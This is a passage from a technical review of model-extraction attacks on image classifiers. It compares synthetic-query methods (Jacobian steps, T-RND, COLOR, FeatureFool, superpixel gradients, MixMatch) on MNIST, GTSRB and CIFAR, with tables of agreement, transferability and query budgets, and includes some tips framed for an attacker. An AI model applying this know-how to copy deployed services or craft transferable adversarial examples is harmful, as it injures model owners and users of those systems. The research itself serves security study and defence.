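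The surrogate therefore learns the target's decision boundaries for noise images, but its training data doesn't determine how it should label a real 7. Random agreement is measured on noise images like those it trained on, and test agreement on real images, which it has never seen. High random agreement can also be trivial. If a target labelled 95% of noise images "8", a surrogate that always answered "8" would have 95% random agreement. Test agreement can also be higher than random agreement. The MNIST surrogates trained only on real seeds had a random agreement of about 10%, no better than chance.

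Juuti and colleagues concluded that natural seeds are necessary for high test agreement. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because the attack with random seeds also made synthetic images differently. They did not try Jacobian-based augmentation from random pixels or line searches between real digits. They also did not test attacks that train a generator to produce the queries, which a later section covers.

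### From 5 to 50 seeds per class

Juuti and colleagues measured what the seeds contribute on their own by training surrogates on 5 to 50 natural images per class, without synthetic queries. They chose the learning rate and the number of passes over the data by five-fold cross-validation. They split the seeds into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeated this until each part had served once as the test, and kept the settings with the best average result.

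Training settings had a large effect on agreement. With ten seeds per class, the fixed settings of Papernot and colleagues gave a test agreement of 40.0% on MNIST and 4.8% on GTSRB. Choosing the settings by cross-validation raised agreement to 82.9% and 32.0% with the same number of images. The low accuracies at round 0 of the MetaMind attack are therefore probably due to short training as well as a lack of data.

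The next table combines these results with those for 5 and 50 seeds per class. The values for 5 seeds follow from the reported gains of 23 points on MNIST and 29 points on GTSRB.

| Seeds per class | MNIST images | MNIST test agreement | GTSRB images | GTSRB test agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 70% | 215 | 18% |
| 10 | 100 | 82.9% | 430 | 32.0% |
| 50 | 500 | 93% | 2,150 | 47% |

The benefit of each extra seed image falls quickly. On MNIST, the first 50 additional images raised agreement by 13 percentage points, and the next 400 raised it by only 10. On GTSRB, the first 215 additional photographs added 14 points, and the next 1,720 added 15. Still, 500 real digits were enough for the surrogate to reach 93% agreement on MNIST. A later section compares this with the number of synthetic queries needed to reach the same level.

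Receiving probabilities instead of hard labels raised agreement by at most three points. It helped targeted transferability more, especially with many seeds. At 50 seeds per class, the targeted success rate on MNIST was 20% with probabilities and 16% with labels. On GTSRB, it was 35% with probabilities and 25% with labels.

Adversarial examples transferred more often on GTSRB than on MNIST, even though agreement was lower. With 5 seeds per class and hard labels, the GTSRB surrogate had an agreement score of about 18%, yet 91% of its non-targeted adversarial examples fooled the target, compared with 20% on MNIST. Juuti and colleagues report a control with random changes for MNIST only, so the GTSRB targets may simply have been easy to fool with changes of this size.

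It is less clear how much the number of seeds matters once the attacker adds synthetic images. In the GTSRB attack of Papernot and colleagues, the least accurate of the three surrogates had half as many seeds as the other two, but it also had a different architecture and trained on half as many images in total.

### Many photographs of few signs

Juuti and colleagues believe agreement was lower on GTSRB than on MNIST because the GTSRB seeds differed more from the target's training images. GTSRB contains sequences of up to 30 photographs of one physical sign from different distances and angles. They kept all photographs of a physical sign in the same split, so none of the attacker's seeds showed a sign that appeared in the target's training images.

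They also used these near-duplicates to explain why targeted transferability on GTSRB stopped rising after 20 to 30 seeds per class. Additional photographs of the same sign gave the surrogate little new information.

The sizes of the splits suggest that near-duplicates also lowered agreement. The GTSRB seed pool contained 2,580 photographs, an average of 60 for each of the 43 classes. If every sequence had the full 30 photographs, the pool covered only 86 signs, an average of two per class, so an attacker with 50 seeds per class had about 50 views of two signs. The MNIST pool held about 6,000 separate digits, so each new seed was a new example. The score of 47% on GTSRB probably understates what an attacker could achieve with photographs of 50 different signs per class.

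GTSRB differs from MNIST in other ways that could lower the score. It has 43 classes instead of ten and 3,072 input values per image instead of 784, and the F-score gives rare signs the same weight as common ones. Juuti and colleagues also noticed that contrast varied widely between photographs. They did not test these explanations separately.

The number of seeds per class is a poor guide to agreement across different tasks. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with Jacobian-based augmentation, starting from 50 seeds per class. With hard labels and a budget of 50,000 queries, the surrogate agreed with the target on only 34.86% of test images. Agreement was 8.91% when they started from ten seeds per class and attacked a classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size and format with 100 classes. Large pools of photographs from similar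 public datasets worked much better in the same experiments, as a later section describes.

Attacks that start from a small seed set of natural images are still in use. For example, *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) applies the attack of Papernot and colleagues and several variants from *PRADA* to spiking networks, whose units communicate through discrete pulses.

### Where experimenters get their seeds

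A fair test needs three separate sets of images: one to train the target, one to supply the seeds and one to measure agreement. Juuti and colleagues set aside about a tenth of MNIST's training images and 2,580 of GTSRB's as possible seeds, trained the targets on the rest, and measured agreement on the official test sets.

Other experimenters took their seeds from the test set. This guarantees that the target has not trained on the seeds, but the seeds may then be among the images used for scoring. Papernot and colleagues avoided this on MNIST by leaving out the 150 seeds when they measured accuracy. For GTSRB, they used the first 500 or 1,000 test photographs as seeds and do not mention leaving them out when describing the experiment.

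Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Copy, Right?*, 2021) also drew the seeds for their Jacobian-based attack from the test set. They trained the target on only half of the training images, so they could have taken seeds from the other half, which they used to train independent models for comparison.

Simple arithmetic shows how much an overlap could matter. Suppose the test set has N images, n of them are seeds, and the surrogate agrees with the target on every seed because it has memorised the answers. If g is its agreement on the remaining images, the reported score is

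(n + (N − n) · g) / N

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues took 500 seeds from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 from the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. They do not mention removing the seeds before scoring in their description of the attacks, though they may have done so. If they did not, the CIFAR-10 agreement of 34.86% could be as low as 31.4% on new images, a modest difference. But the CIFAR-100 agreement of 8.91% could come entirely from the seeds, because it represents only 891 matching images, fewer than the 1,000 seeds.

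Removing the seeds from the test set is not enough if near-duplicates remain. When one photograph from a sequence of 30 of the same sign is a seed, the test set may still contain the other 29. Juuti and colleagues point out that Papernot and colleagues did not keep the signs in their GTSRB seeds out of the test images. A surrogate can score well on such a test by recognising individual signs, which would not help an attacker whose photographs come from other streets.

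Taking seeds from the target's training images would distort the results in a different way. Networks usually classify their training images more accurately than new ones, so the simulated attacker would receive fewer wrong labels than a real attacker could expect. This can happen by accident if an experimenter samples the target's training images and the seeds independently from the same public dataset. If the target trains on 90% of the dataset, on average 90% of the seeds will also be training images. The test set would still be separate, so the agreement score alone would not reveal the problem.

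Transferability scores also depend on which images are altered. Juuti and colleagues made their adversarial examples from the seeds, which the surrogate had trained on, whereas Papernot and colleagues altered all 10,000 MNIST test images, of which at most 150 were seeds. An attacker may well want to alter images they already have, but the success rate on those images may not hold for new ones.

The hand-drawn digits avoid all of these overlaps, but MNIST seeds come from the same collection as the scoring images, even after the experimenter removes the seeds from the scoring set. Part of the MNIST seeds' 14-point lead in accuracy may therefore come from this shared source, which would not help an attacker without access to the target's data source.

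## Which ways of synthesising images raise agreement most?

In 2018, Juuti and colleagues compared five ways an attacker can alter seed images, giving each method the same number of seeds and about 100,000 queries. They tested the methods on digits and road signs, and the worst method on one dataset was the best on the other.

### The update rules

As before, c is the label the target gave x, λ is the step size, and L_c(x) = −ln p_c(x) is the surrogate's loss for class c. The new symbol j stands for a randomly chosen class other than c.

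| Method | Rule for the new image | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|
| N FGSM | x + λ · sign(∇L_c(x)) | 2 |
| N I-FGSM | m repetitions of x ← x + (λ/m) · sign(∇L_c(x)) | 2 |
| T-RND FGSM | x − λ · sign(∇L_j(x)) | 4 |
| T-RND I-FGSM | m repetitions of x ← x − (λ/m) · sign(∇L_j(x)) | 4 |
| COLOR | x plus one random shift per colour channel | 4 |

Juuti and colleagues used N FGSM, the loss version of Jacobian-based augmentation, as the baseline. The "N" stands for non-targeted, because the step moves an image away from its current class but not towards any particular other class.

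The iterative form, I-FGSM, divides the step into m smaller ones and recomputes the gradient after each, which uses no extra queries. With λ = 0.1 and m = 5, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by 0.1, while one whose gradient is positive three times and negative twice moves by only 0.02. A single step would move both by 0.1.

T-RND moves the image towards class j, because the minus sign in its rule lowers the loss for j and so raises j's probability. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) write the rule with the surrogate's Jacobian in place of the loss gradient but keep the minus sign. If that Jacobian contains the derivatives of the surrogate's outputs, the rule as written moves the image away from j.

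COLOR needs no surrogate. It makes a greyscale image lighter or darker by λ. In a colour image, it shifts the red, green and blue channels separately, with the same shift for every pixel in a channel.

The expansion factor is how many times larger the image set becomes in each round. A factor of 2 means one new image for every existing one, and a factor of 4 means three. T-RND could use a factor as high as the number of classes, but Juuti and colleagues chose 4. A later rerun, *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, instead made nine T-RND variants or four COLOR variants of each image added in the previous round.

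The T-RND and COLOR attacks quadrupled the image set in each round, while the baseline doubled it. From 100 MNIST seeds, five quadruplings and ten doublings both give 102,400 images. From 430 GTSRB seeds, four quadruplings and eight doublings both give 110,080, although *PRADA* prints the total as 110,800 in one place and 110,880 in another. T-RND and COLOR therefore retrained the surrogate half as often as the baseline, and their images were at most half as many steps from a seed. The comparison does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the update rule.

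T-RND was meant to reduce overlap between synthetic images. In the worst case, overlap leaves the baseline with only 11 distinct images per seed after ten rounds. Suppose T-RND has one fixed sign pattern for each of the nine other digits and the target's label never changes. An image made from a given seed then depends only on the number of steps towards each digit, which allows 2,002 combinations in five rounds. The attacker makes 1,024 images per seed, so duplicates are possible but no longer inevitable.

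### Agreement after about 100,000 queries

Each attack started from ten seeds per class and received only hard labels. Juuti and colleagues set λ to 0.1 (25.5/255) and chose the training settings by cross-validation. Agreement is again the macro-averaged F-score, and targeted transferability counts only adversarial examples that are classified as the attacker's chosen class. The scores in the table were calculated by adding the reported gains and losses to the baseline scores. The top row shows surrogates trained on the seeds alone.

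| Method | MNIST agreement | MNIST targeted transferability | GTSRB agreement | GTSRB targeted transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.829 | 0.065 | 0.320 | 0.169 |
| N FGSM (baseline) | 0.960 | 0.283 | 0.396 | 0.593 |
| N I-FGSM | 0.959 | 0.277 | 0.452 | 0.518 |
| T-RND FGSM | 0.968 | 0.329 | 0.261 | 0.595 |
| T-RND I-FGSM | 0.967 | 0.326 | 0.508 | 0.763 |
| COLOR | 0.889 | 0.064 | 0.639 | 0.095 |

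On MNIST, the choice of gradient method hardly affected agreement. The four scores are within one percentage point of each other, and Juuti and colleagues report no standard deviations, so T-RND's small lead may be due to chance. COLOR scored 0.071 below the baseline but 0.06 above the seeds alone.

The differences on GTSRB were much larger. COLOR raised agreement by 0.243 over the baseline, and iterative T-RND raised it by 0.112. Single-step T-RND used about 110,000 queries but lowered agreement by 0.135, to 0.261, which is less than the surrogate achieved with 430 seeds and no synthetic images.

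Juuti and colleagues do not discuss this loss from the single-step method. They write that targeted methods increased agreement on GTSRB, and in their conclusion they recommend T-RND without restricting it to the iterative form. The single step may have failed because a gradient is accurate only close to the image where it is computed. Moving towards one particular sign out of 42 others may require more precision than moving away from the current class, and the iterative method can correct its direction along the way.

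A later experiment also found that T-RND does not help with every dataset. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the surrogates' top-3 accuracy, which is the share of images whose true class is among the three the surrogate rates most probable. T-RND reached 62.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.9% for plain Jacobian steps, but it was about five points worse on GTSRB (21.7% against 26.8%) and on photographs of skin lesions. Top-3 accuracy is a different measure from agreement, so these figures are only indirect evidence of agreement.

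*PRADA* reports up to 46 points higher agreement than earlier attacks. This figure comes from GTSRB, where COLOR reached 62.5% in a separate experiment and the original attack of Papernot and colleagues reached 16.9%. The two attacks differ in their training settings as well as their images. The baseline in the table makes its images the same way as the original attack but uses tuned settings, and it reached 39.6%, so about half of the 46 points came from better training.

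### Why colour shifts help with signs and hurt with digits

Juuti and colleagues suspect that COLOR worked on GTSRB because contrast varies widely between the photographs. A road sign may be in shade, in glare or under a grey sky, and an attacker with ten photographs per class has seen few of these conditions. Changing a photograph's brightness or tint gives an image that could show the same sign at another time of day. The target has probably learned to classify such images correctly, so its answers help train the surrogate for the photographs in the test set.

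Raising the pixel values of an MNIST digit by 0.1 turns its black background dark grey, and lowering them dims the white strokes. COLOR uses its queries on these brightness changes, which don't appear in the test set. The test digits differ from the seeds mainly in slant, thickness and handwriting style, which COLOR doesn't change.

It also produces few distinct greyscale images. If every shift raises or lowers brightness by exactly λ, an image has only two possible variants, so making three from each image guarantees a duplicate. After five rounds, each seed has 1,024 descendants, counting itself, but only 11 possible net shifts, from −5λ to +5λ. Clipping at black and white complicates this count but adds no new shapes. With three colour channels, each image has eight possible variants per step instead of two.

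The lighting explanation is plausible, but Juuti and colleagues did not test it. They could have equalised the contrast of all the photographs before the attack and checked whether COLOR lost its advantage. Since GTSRB differs from MNIST in several other ways, two datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

### Transferability and step size

COLOR gave the highest agreement on GTSRB but the lowest targeted transferability, 0.095 compared with 0.763 for iterative T-RND. Agreement depends on the labels of natural images, while the success of an adversarial example depends on how the target responds when many pixels change by small amounts in different directions. COLOR only shifts whole channels, so the attacker never submits images with such changes. The surrogate can therefore learn to recognise signs under different lighting even though its gradients poorly approximate the target's.

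Training on gradient-based queries directly prepares the surrogate for the transferability test. Juuti and colleagues made the test's adversarial examples by applying I-FGSM to the seeds, and T-RND I-FGSM also makes its queries by using I-FGSM to push seeds towards other classes. The surrogate has therefore trained on the target's responses to images very similar to those in the test.

On GTSRB, COLOR did poorly only in targeted attacks, and 98.4% of its adversarial examples were still misclassified. On MNIST, the misclassification rate fell from 77.0% with the baseline to 27.0% with COLOR.

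Larger step sizes improved both agreement and transferability on MNIST, but Juuti and colleagues report that larger steps lowered agreement on GTSRB while improving transferability. The next table shows iterative T-RND at two step sizes. The results for the larger step come from a separate experiment.

| Dataset | Step size | Agreement | Targeted transferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5/255 | 96.7% | 32.6% |
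| MNIST | 64/255 | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| GTSRB | 25.5/255 | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GTSRB | 64/255 | 47.6% | 84.8% |

Something other than the step size may account for part of these differences. COLOR appears in both experiments with almost the same step, yet its agreement on GTSRB was 63.9% in one and 62.5% in the other, and its targeted transferability rose from 9.5% to 27.5%. T-RND's three-point loss of agreement is not much larger than COLOR's unexplained 1.4-point difference.

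There are still reasons to expect the pattern. The larger step changes each pixel of a seed by 64/255, the most the test allowed for adversarial examples. A change that large leaves a white digit on a black background legible, but it could hide the detail in a dark photograph of a sign. An attacker should therefore start with small steps for agreement on photographs and try larger ones for adversarial examples.

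### Feature-based queries and superpixel gradients

Later attacks use a more elaborate way of altering real images. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *CloudLeak*, introduced FeatureFool, which works on features, the values that a hidden layer of the surrogate computes from an image. The attacker takes a source photograph x_s and a guide photograph x_g from another class, and searches for an image x′ that minimises

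d(x′, x_s) + w · max( D(φ(x′), φ(x_g)) − D(φ(x′), φ(x_s)) + M, 0 )

Here φ(x) is the list of features, d measures the distance between images, D measures the distance between features, and w sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the new image close to the source. The second term falls to zero once the new image's features are closer to the guide's than to the source's by a margin M. The new image looks like the source to a person, but the surrogate computes features for it that are similar to the guide's.

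Yu and colleagues look for queries that the surrogate classifies with the least confidence, because these should lie near a decision boundary. In their example of a two-class linear model with p inputs, about p suitable points on the target's boundary are enough to determine it, while points chosen at random reveal much less. However, the attacker can search only for the surrogate's boundary, which may be far from the target's in the early rounds.

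Yu and colleagues attacked services from Microsoft, IBM, Google, Face++ and Clarifai, and put their budget at about 3,000 queries, compared with about 7,000 for Papernot and colleagues and 111,000 for Juuti and colleagues. The reduction cannot all come from FeatureFool, because the surrogates were networks already trained by others on large collections of photographs or faces, and the attack retrained only their last few layers. Each round also drew new natural images, whereas Jacobian-based augmentation reuses the original seeds. Yu and colleagues describe their surrogates as near-perfect copies, but their main measure is test error, which does not show whether a surrogate shares the target's mistakes.

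Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample*, alter images in order to estimate the target's own gradient. The obvious method is to change one pixel value, submit the image and record how the probabilities change. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, this takes 150,528 queries plus one for the original. They reduce the number by dividing the image into superpixels, connected regions of similar colour and texture, and changing a whole region at once:

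g = ( f(x + εE) − f(x) ) / ε

Here f is the target's output, ε is a tiny change, and E is 1 for the pixels of one superpixel in one colour channel and 0 elsewhere. The attacker discards every value of g below half the largest in its channel, treating positive and negative values separately. The attacker then trains the surrogate to match the target's outputs and the remaining gradients.

With 10,000 real photographs, the attack made about 132,000 queries, or 13 per photograph, which corresponds to one for the original and three for each of about four superpixels. When the target returned full probabilities, agreement on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, reached 60.7% with 10,000 photographs and 67.5% with 20,000. The best of five attacks that train an image generator reached 58.4% with the same 20,000 photographs and nearly four times as many queries. On a dataset of 67 types of indoor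 scene, the superpixel attack did slightly worse than the best of these attacks with 10,000 photographs and slightly better with 20,000.

Superpixel gradients reduce the number of photographs an attacker needs, but not necessarily the number of queries. For a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease, submitting 20,000 photographs once each gave 39.6% agreement. The superpixel attack reached 42.1% with the same number of photographs but 278,000 queries. An attacker with plenty of photographs might do better by using the extra queries to submit new ones.

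The large lead that Zhao and colleagues report on Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, is unreliable because their data seems to contain a copying error. The agreement and accuracy figures for three competing attacks on Caltech-256 match, to two decimal places, those for three different attacks on CUB-200. Their own results for 10,000 and 15,000 photographs are also identical on the two datasets.

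The attack also needs precise numbers. Zhao and colleagues set ε to 0.00001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store is 1/255, almost 400 times larger, so an interface that accepts only 8-bit images would lose the alteration. Their "hard-label" access still includes the confidence of the top class. Under this form of access, agreement on CUB-200 with 20,000 photographs fell to 34.7%, about three points above the best competing attack.

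### Crops, flips and mixed images

An attacker can also enlarge the training set without submitting the new images. Flipping or cropping a photograph usually leaves its class unchanged, so the attacker can reuse the original's label. MixUp also reuses existing labels, by blending two images and their labels in the same proportions. For example, a blend of 70% of a "3" and 30% of an "8" gets the label 0.7 for "3" and 0.3 for "8".

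MixMatch combines these techniques with natural images that the target has never labelled. It averages the surrogate's predictions over several flipped or cropped versions of an unlabelled image, shifts the average towards the most likely class, and uses the result as the label. Dziedzic and colleagues compared it with Jacobian-based augmentation from 150 seeds and with ordinary queries from the target's problem domain. The table gives the percentage of test labels on which surrogate and target agreed. MixMatch used 8,000 queries on every dataset, and the second column gives the number of queries the other two methods used. SVHN is a set of street-level photographs of house numbers.

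| Dataset | Queries for the other two methods | Jacobian steps | Natural queries | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 81.5 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | 24,000 | 26.6 | 95.3 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 31.1 | 66.0 | 92.2 |

The MixMatch attacker had 16,000 natural images, half of them unlabelled, while the Jacobian attacker had 150, so the gap between them is mostly due to data. The comparison between MixMatch and natural queries is more evenly matched. On CIFAR-10, MixMatch gained 26 points with slightly fewer queries, though it also used a different surrogate architecture and training procedure.

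MixMatch needs very few labels from the target on an easy task. With 100 labelled digits and 100 unlabelled ones, the surrogate of Dziedzic and colleagues reached 98.0% accuracy against the target's 99.4%, so the two agreed on between about 97% and 99% of images. The surrogates that Juuti and colleagues trained on 100 labelled digits alone had an agreement score of 82.9%. An attacker who can find more images but cannot make more queries should therefore train on the unlabelled images too.

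Augmentation can also improve attacks that start from synthetic images. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) tested it on queries from a generative model, and accuracy and agreement on CIFAR-10 both rose by about 12%. The paper's explanation is that more varied images reduce overfitting, where a surrogate memorises its training set instead of learning general patterns.

The success of COLOR on road signs may have a similar cause. If changing an image's brightness rarely alters the target's label, the attacker could brighten and darken the seeds, reuse their labels and avoid almost all of the 110,000 queries. Juuti and colleagues did not compare COLOR with this attack, so it is unclear how much of COLOR's gain came from the target's labels for the synthetic images and how much from the extra variety in the training images.

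## How much agreement does a larger query budget buy?

Papers on model extraction usually report agreement only once, after the attacker has spent the whole query budget, so readers cannot tell whether the later queries raised it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach the same score. The survey does not rank attacks from different papers because the attacks differ in too many other ways. Oliynyk and colleagues likewise found that only a small fraction of published attacks on image classifiers can be compared with each other. The best evidence on budgets therefore comes from experiments that track one attack on one target as queries accumulate.

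### The same seeds before and after 100,000 queries

Juuti and colleagues measured agreement twice for each of their main attacks, once with ten seeds per class and no synthetic images, and again after using the full budget of 102,400 queries on MNIST and 110,880 on GTSRB. T-RND here is the iterative version with the larger step size, and all scores are macro-averaged F-scores.

| Dataset | Attack | Seeds only | Full budget | Gain in points |
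|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Papernot and colleagues | 40.0% | 95.1% | 55.1 |
| MNIST | T-RND | 82.9% | 97.9% | 15.0 |
| GTSRB | Papernot and colleagues | 4.8% | 16.9% | 12.1 |
| GTSRB | T-RND | 32.0% | 47.6% | 15.6 |
| GTSRB | COLOR | 32.0% | 62.5% | 30.5 |

On MNIST, the synthetic queries appear to add 55 points in one attack and 15 in the other, but the two attacks had different scores before they made any synthetic images. The scores differed because Papernot and colleagues' attack used fixed training settings, with ten passes over the data, instead of cross-validated ones.

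The baseline from the previous section can separate the effects of training and queries. It makes images the same way as the attack of Papernot and colleagues but uses the tuned settings.

| Training settings | MNIST, seeds only | MNIST, full budget | GTSRB, seeds only | GTSRB, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 40.0% | 95.1% | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Tuned | 82.9% | 96.0% | 32.0% | 39.6% |

On MNIST, tuning raised agreement by 43 points when the attacker had only seeds but by less than one point at the full budget, so more queries can make up for poor training there. On GTSRB, tuning still raised agreement by 23 points after 110,000 queries. An attacker with fixed settings and the full budget reached only about half the agreement of one with tuned settings and 430 photographs. With tuned settings, single-step synthetic images added 7.6 points on GTSRB, so most of COLOR's 30-point gain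 depended on the choice of images rather than their number.

A larger query budget also means more training. In ten passes, the surrogate processes 1,000 images, counting repeats, if it trains on 100 seeds, and more than a million if it trains on the final MNIST set. Part of the 55-point gain must therefore come from longer training, which would have required no extra queries.

Juuti and colleagues also plotted the MNIST results after each round, averaged over ten sets of seeds. They trained the Jacobian-based surrogate with the fixed settings, the target's own settings and the cross-validated ones, and all three converged to the same test agreement. Random agreement stopped rising at 6,400 queries, so the last 94% of the budget did not improve it.

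With cross-validated settings, transferability began to rise steeply only after the seventh round, at 12,800 queries. Juuti and colleagues attributed this to dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. An attacker who stopped querying when random agreement levelled off would have missed this rise.

### Natural and synthetic images at the same price

The seed-count experiment described earlier shows what the attacker could have gained by submitting more natural images instead. Agreement was 93% with 500 digits (50 × 10 classes) and 47% with 2,150 GTSRB photographs of signs (50 × 43 classes). T-RND used 52 times as many queries to reach 47.6% on GTSRB.

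The next table compares ways of adding to a set of ten seed images per class. The numbers of natural images and queries are calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Added images | Extra queries | Points gained | Extra queries per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Natural | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| MNIST | T-RND | 102,300 | 15.0 | 6,820 |
| GTSRB | Natural | 1,720 | 15 | 115 |
| GTSRB | T-RND | 110,450 | 15.6 | 7,080 |
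| GTSRB | COLOR | 110,450 | 30.5 | 3,620 |

These averages make synthetic queries look worse than they are early in an attack. The T-RND attack on MNIST may have passed 93% long before it ended, but *PRADA* does not list the scores for each round. The last few percentage points of agreement are also harder to gain than the first, and the experiment with natural images stopped at 93%, so it is unclear how many real digits would give 97.9%.

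On GTSRB, the comparison probably underrates natural images, because many of the 2,150 photographs showed the same few signs. Juuti and colleagues also do not state whether the 93% and 47% come from hard labels or probabilities, and this could shift the figures by up to three points. None of these problems is large enough to explain a fiftyfold difference in the number of queries. Juuti and colleagues also concluded that synthetic samples are less efficient than natural ones.

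Synthetic queries can still be worthwhile for an attacker who has run out of photographs. COLOR reached 62.5% agreement from 430 photographs of signs, while five times as many photographs without synthetic queries gave 47%. The query count also doesn't include the work of collecting 50 photographs of each of 43 signs, which is harder for the rarer signs.

These budgets are large relative to the number of images the targets trained on, a comparison used in *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025). In *PRADA*, the MNIST target trained on about 54,000 digits and the GTSRB target on 36,629 photographs of signs, so the attacker submitted about 1.9 queries per training image on MNIST and 3.0 on GTSRB.

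In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether an attacker could get labels more cheaply elsewhere. They estimate that commercial services would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for $2,000 to $2,400. Compared with paying $2,400 for labels, an attack with 102,400 queries saves money only if each query costs less than about 2.3 cents and the surrogate is good enough to use.

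### From 100 to 102,400 queries in a 2026 rerun

In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa ran four attacks with the same budget as the MNIST experiments in *PRADA* and reported how agreement changed as the number of queries grew. They attacked conventional and spiking classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each attack started from 100 seed images, ten per class, and received 102,400 hard labels.

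The conventional targets had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and the surrogates had the same architecture. The targets correctly classified 98.5% of test images on MNIST, 92.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 80.2% on CIFAR-10. In each round, Moshruba and Parsa continued training the existing surrogate for ten passes over the enlarged set.

For the conventional MNIST target, the attack of Papernot and colleagues produced these results, averaged over three runs:

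| Total queries | Test agreement | Queries since previous row | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.4% | | |
| 800 | 89.8% | 700 | 17.4 |
| 102,400 | 96.3% | 101,600 | 6.5 |

The first 700 synthetic queries produced almost three quarters of the total gain. They took about 40 queries per percentage point, the same as natural digits in *PRADA*. After that, each further point needed about 15,600 queries. Some of the early gain again comes from extra training, because the surrogate had gone through four rounds of training by the time it reached 800 images. T-RND ended slightly higher, at 98.1%.

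The same number of single-step synthetic queries raised agreement by 24 points here, compared with 55 or 13 in *PRADA*, depending mainly on how well the attacker had trained the first surrogate.

The next table gives the final results for all the conventional targets. These results come from separate runs, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

| Dataset | Attack | Test agreement | Random agreement | Non-targeted transferability | Targeted transferability |
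|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Papernot and colleagues | 0.961 | 0.600 | 0.527 | 0.114 |
| MNIST | N I-FGSM | 0.870 | 0.211 | 0.120 | 0.010 |
| MNIST | T-RND I-FGSM | 0.984 | 0.621 | 0.712 | 0.503 |
| MNIST | COLOR | 0.834 | 0.309 | 0.252 | 0.066 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Papernot and colleagues | 0.775 | 0.663 | 0.840 | 0.279 |
| Fashion-MNIST | N I-FGSM | 0.787 | 0.351 | 0.733 | 0.243 |
| Fashion-MNIST | T-RND I-FGSM | 0.807 | 0.666 | 0.855 | 0.537 |
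| Fashion-MNIST | COLOR | 0.728 | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.121 |
| CIFAR-10 | Papernot and colleagues | 0.244 | 0.654 | 0.437 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10 | N I-FGSM | 0.226 | 0.629 | 0.467 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10 | T-RND I-FGSM | 0.249 | 0.603 | 0.505 | 0.047 |
| CIFAR-10 | COLOR | 0.307 | 0.146 | 0.510 | 0.064 |

Agreement at a given query budget depends heavily on the task. With 102,400 queries, surrogates reached up to 98% agreement on digits and 81% on clothing, but no more than 31% on the photographs in CIFAR-10. A surrogate that always predicted the same class would agree with an accurate CIFAR-10 target on about 10% of the test images.

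The methods rank in the same order on MNIST as in *PRADA*: iterative T-RND, the single-step method, N I-FGSM and then COLOR. The gaps are much wider, though, with N I-FGSM 9 points behind the single-step method in Moshruba and Parsa's experiments and only 0.1 points behind in *PRADA*. Step size may explain this, since Moshruba and Parsa let N I-FGSM change each pixel by at most 8/255 per round, compared with 25.5/255 for the single-step method. *PRADA* used 25.5/255 for both.

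COLOR came last on both greyscale datasets and first on CIFAR-10, the only one in colour, as it had on the colour photographs of GTSRB in *PRADA*. But its lead on CIFAR-10 was only six points, and all four attacks performed poorly there. The three gradient methods were within about three points of each other on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Moshruba and Parsa's two sets of runs differed by up to 4.4 points, so these smaller gaps may be due to chance.

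Several other differences make the numbers hard to compare with those in *PRADA*:

- Moshruba and Parsa report the plain share of equal labels, while Juuti and colleagues report an F-score.
- They did not tune the training settings for each attack.
- Their T-RND and COLOR attacks enlarged the image set at different rates, as described earlier.
- They drew the seeds from the training data, so some seeds may also have trained the target, whereas Juuti and colleagues kept the two sets apart.

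In the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST attacks, Moshruba and Parsa also allowed query pixels to go down to −1, although pixels in the datasets ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A real attacker might lack this advantage. An ordinary image file cannot store a pixel darker than black, so a service that accepts only such files would change or reject some of these queries. The random test images covered the same extended range, which makes the random agreement scores on these two datasets hard to compare with those in *PRADA*.

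### When the target's answers are partly random

The spiking targets show how extra queries can even lower agreement. Moshruba and Parsa converted each image into pulses over ten time steps. At each step, a pixel produced a pulse with a probability equal to its brightness. A mid-grey pixel produces five pulses on average, but the number varies each time, so the target can give the same image different labels.

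A surrogate that always gives the same answer cannot match such a target perfectly. To estimate the limit, Moshruba and Parsa submitted each of N images K = 25 times. If m(x) is how often the most frequent label for image x appeared, then

output consistency = (sum of m(x) over all N images) / (N × K)

If the target labels an image "3" in 15 of 25 queries and "8" in the other ten, the best a surrogate can do is always answer "3", which will match a new answer about 60% of the time. Output consistency averages this limit over all the images. It slightly overstates the limit when several labels are almost equally common, because the most frequent label in 25 queries may be ahead by chance.

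| Dataset | Output consistency, test images | Output consistency, random images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.997 | 0.636 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.959 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.809 | 0.547 |

Agreement on random images was 0.191 lower with the spiking targets than with the conventional ones, averaged over the four attacks and three datasets. When Moshruba and Parsa divided each spiking score by its limit, the gap shrank to 0.039. Most of the difference therefore came from the spiking targets' inconsistent answers, although a substantial gap remained for the three gradient methods on CIFAR-10.

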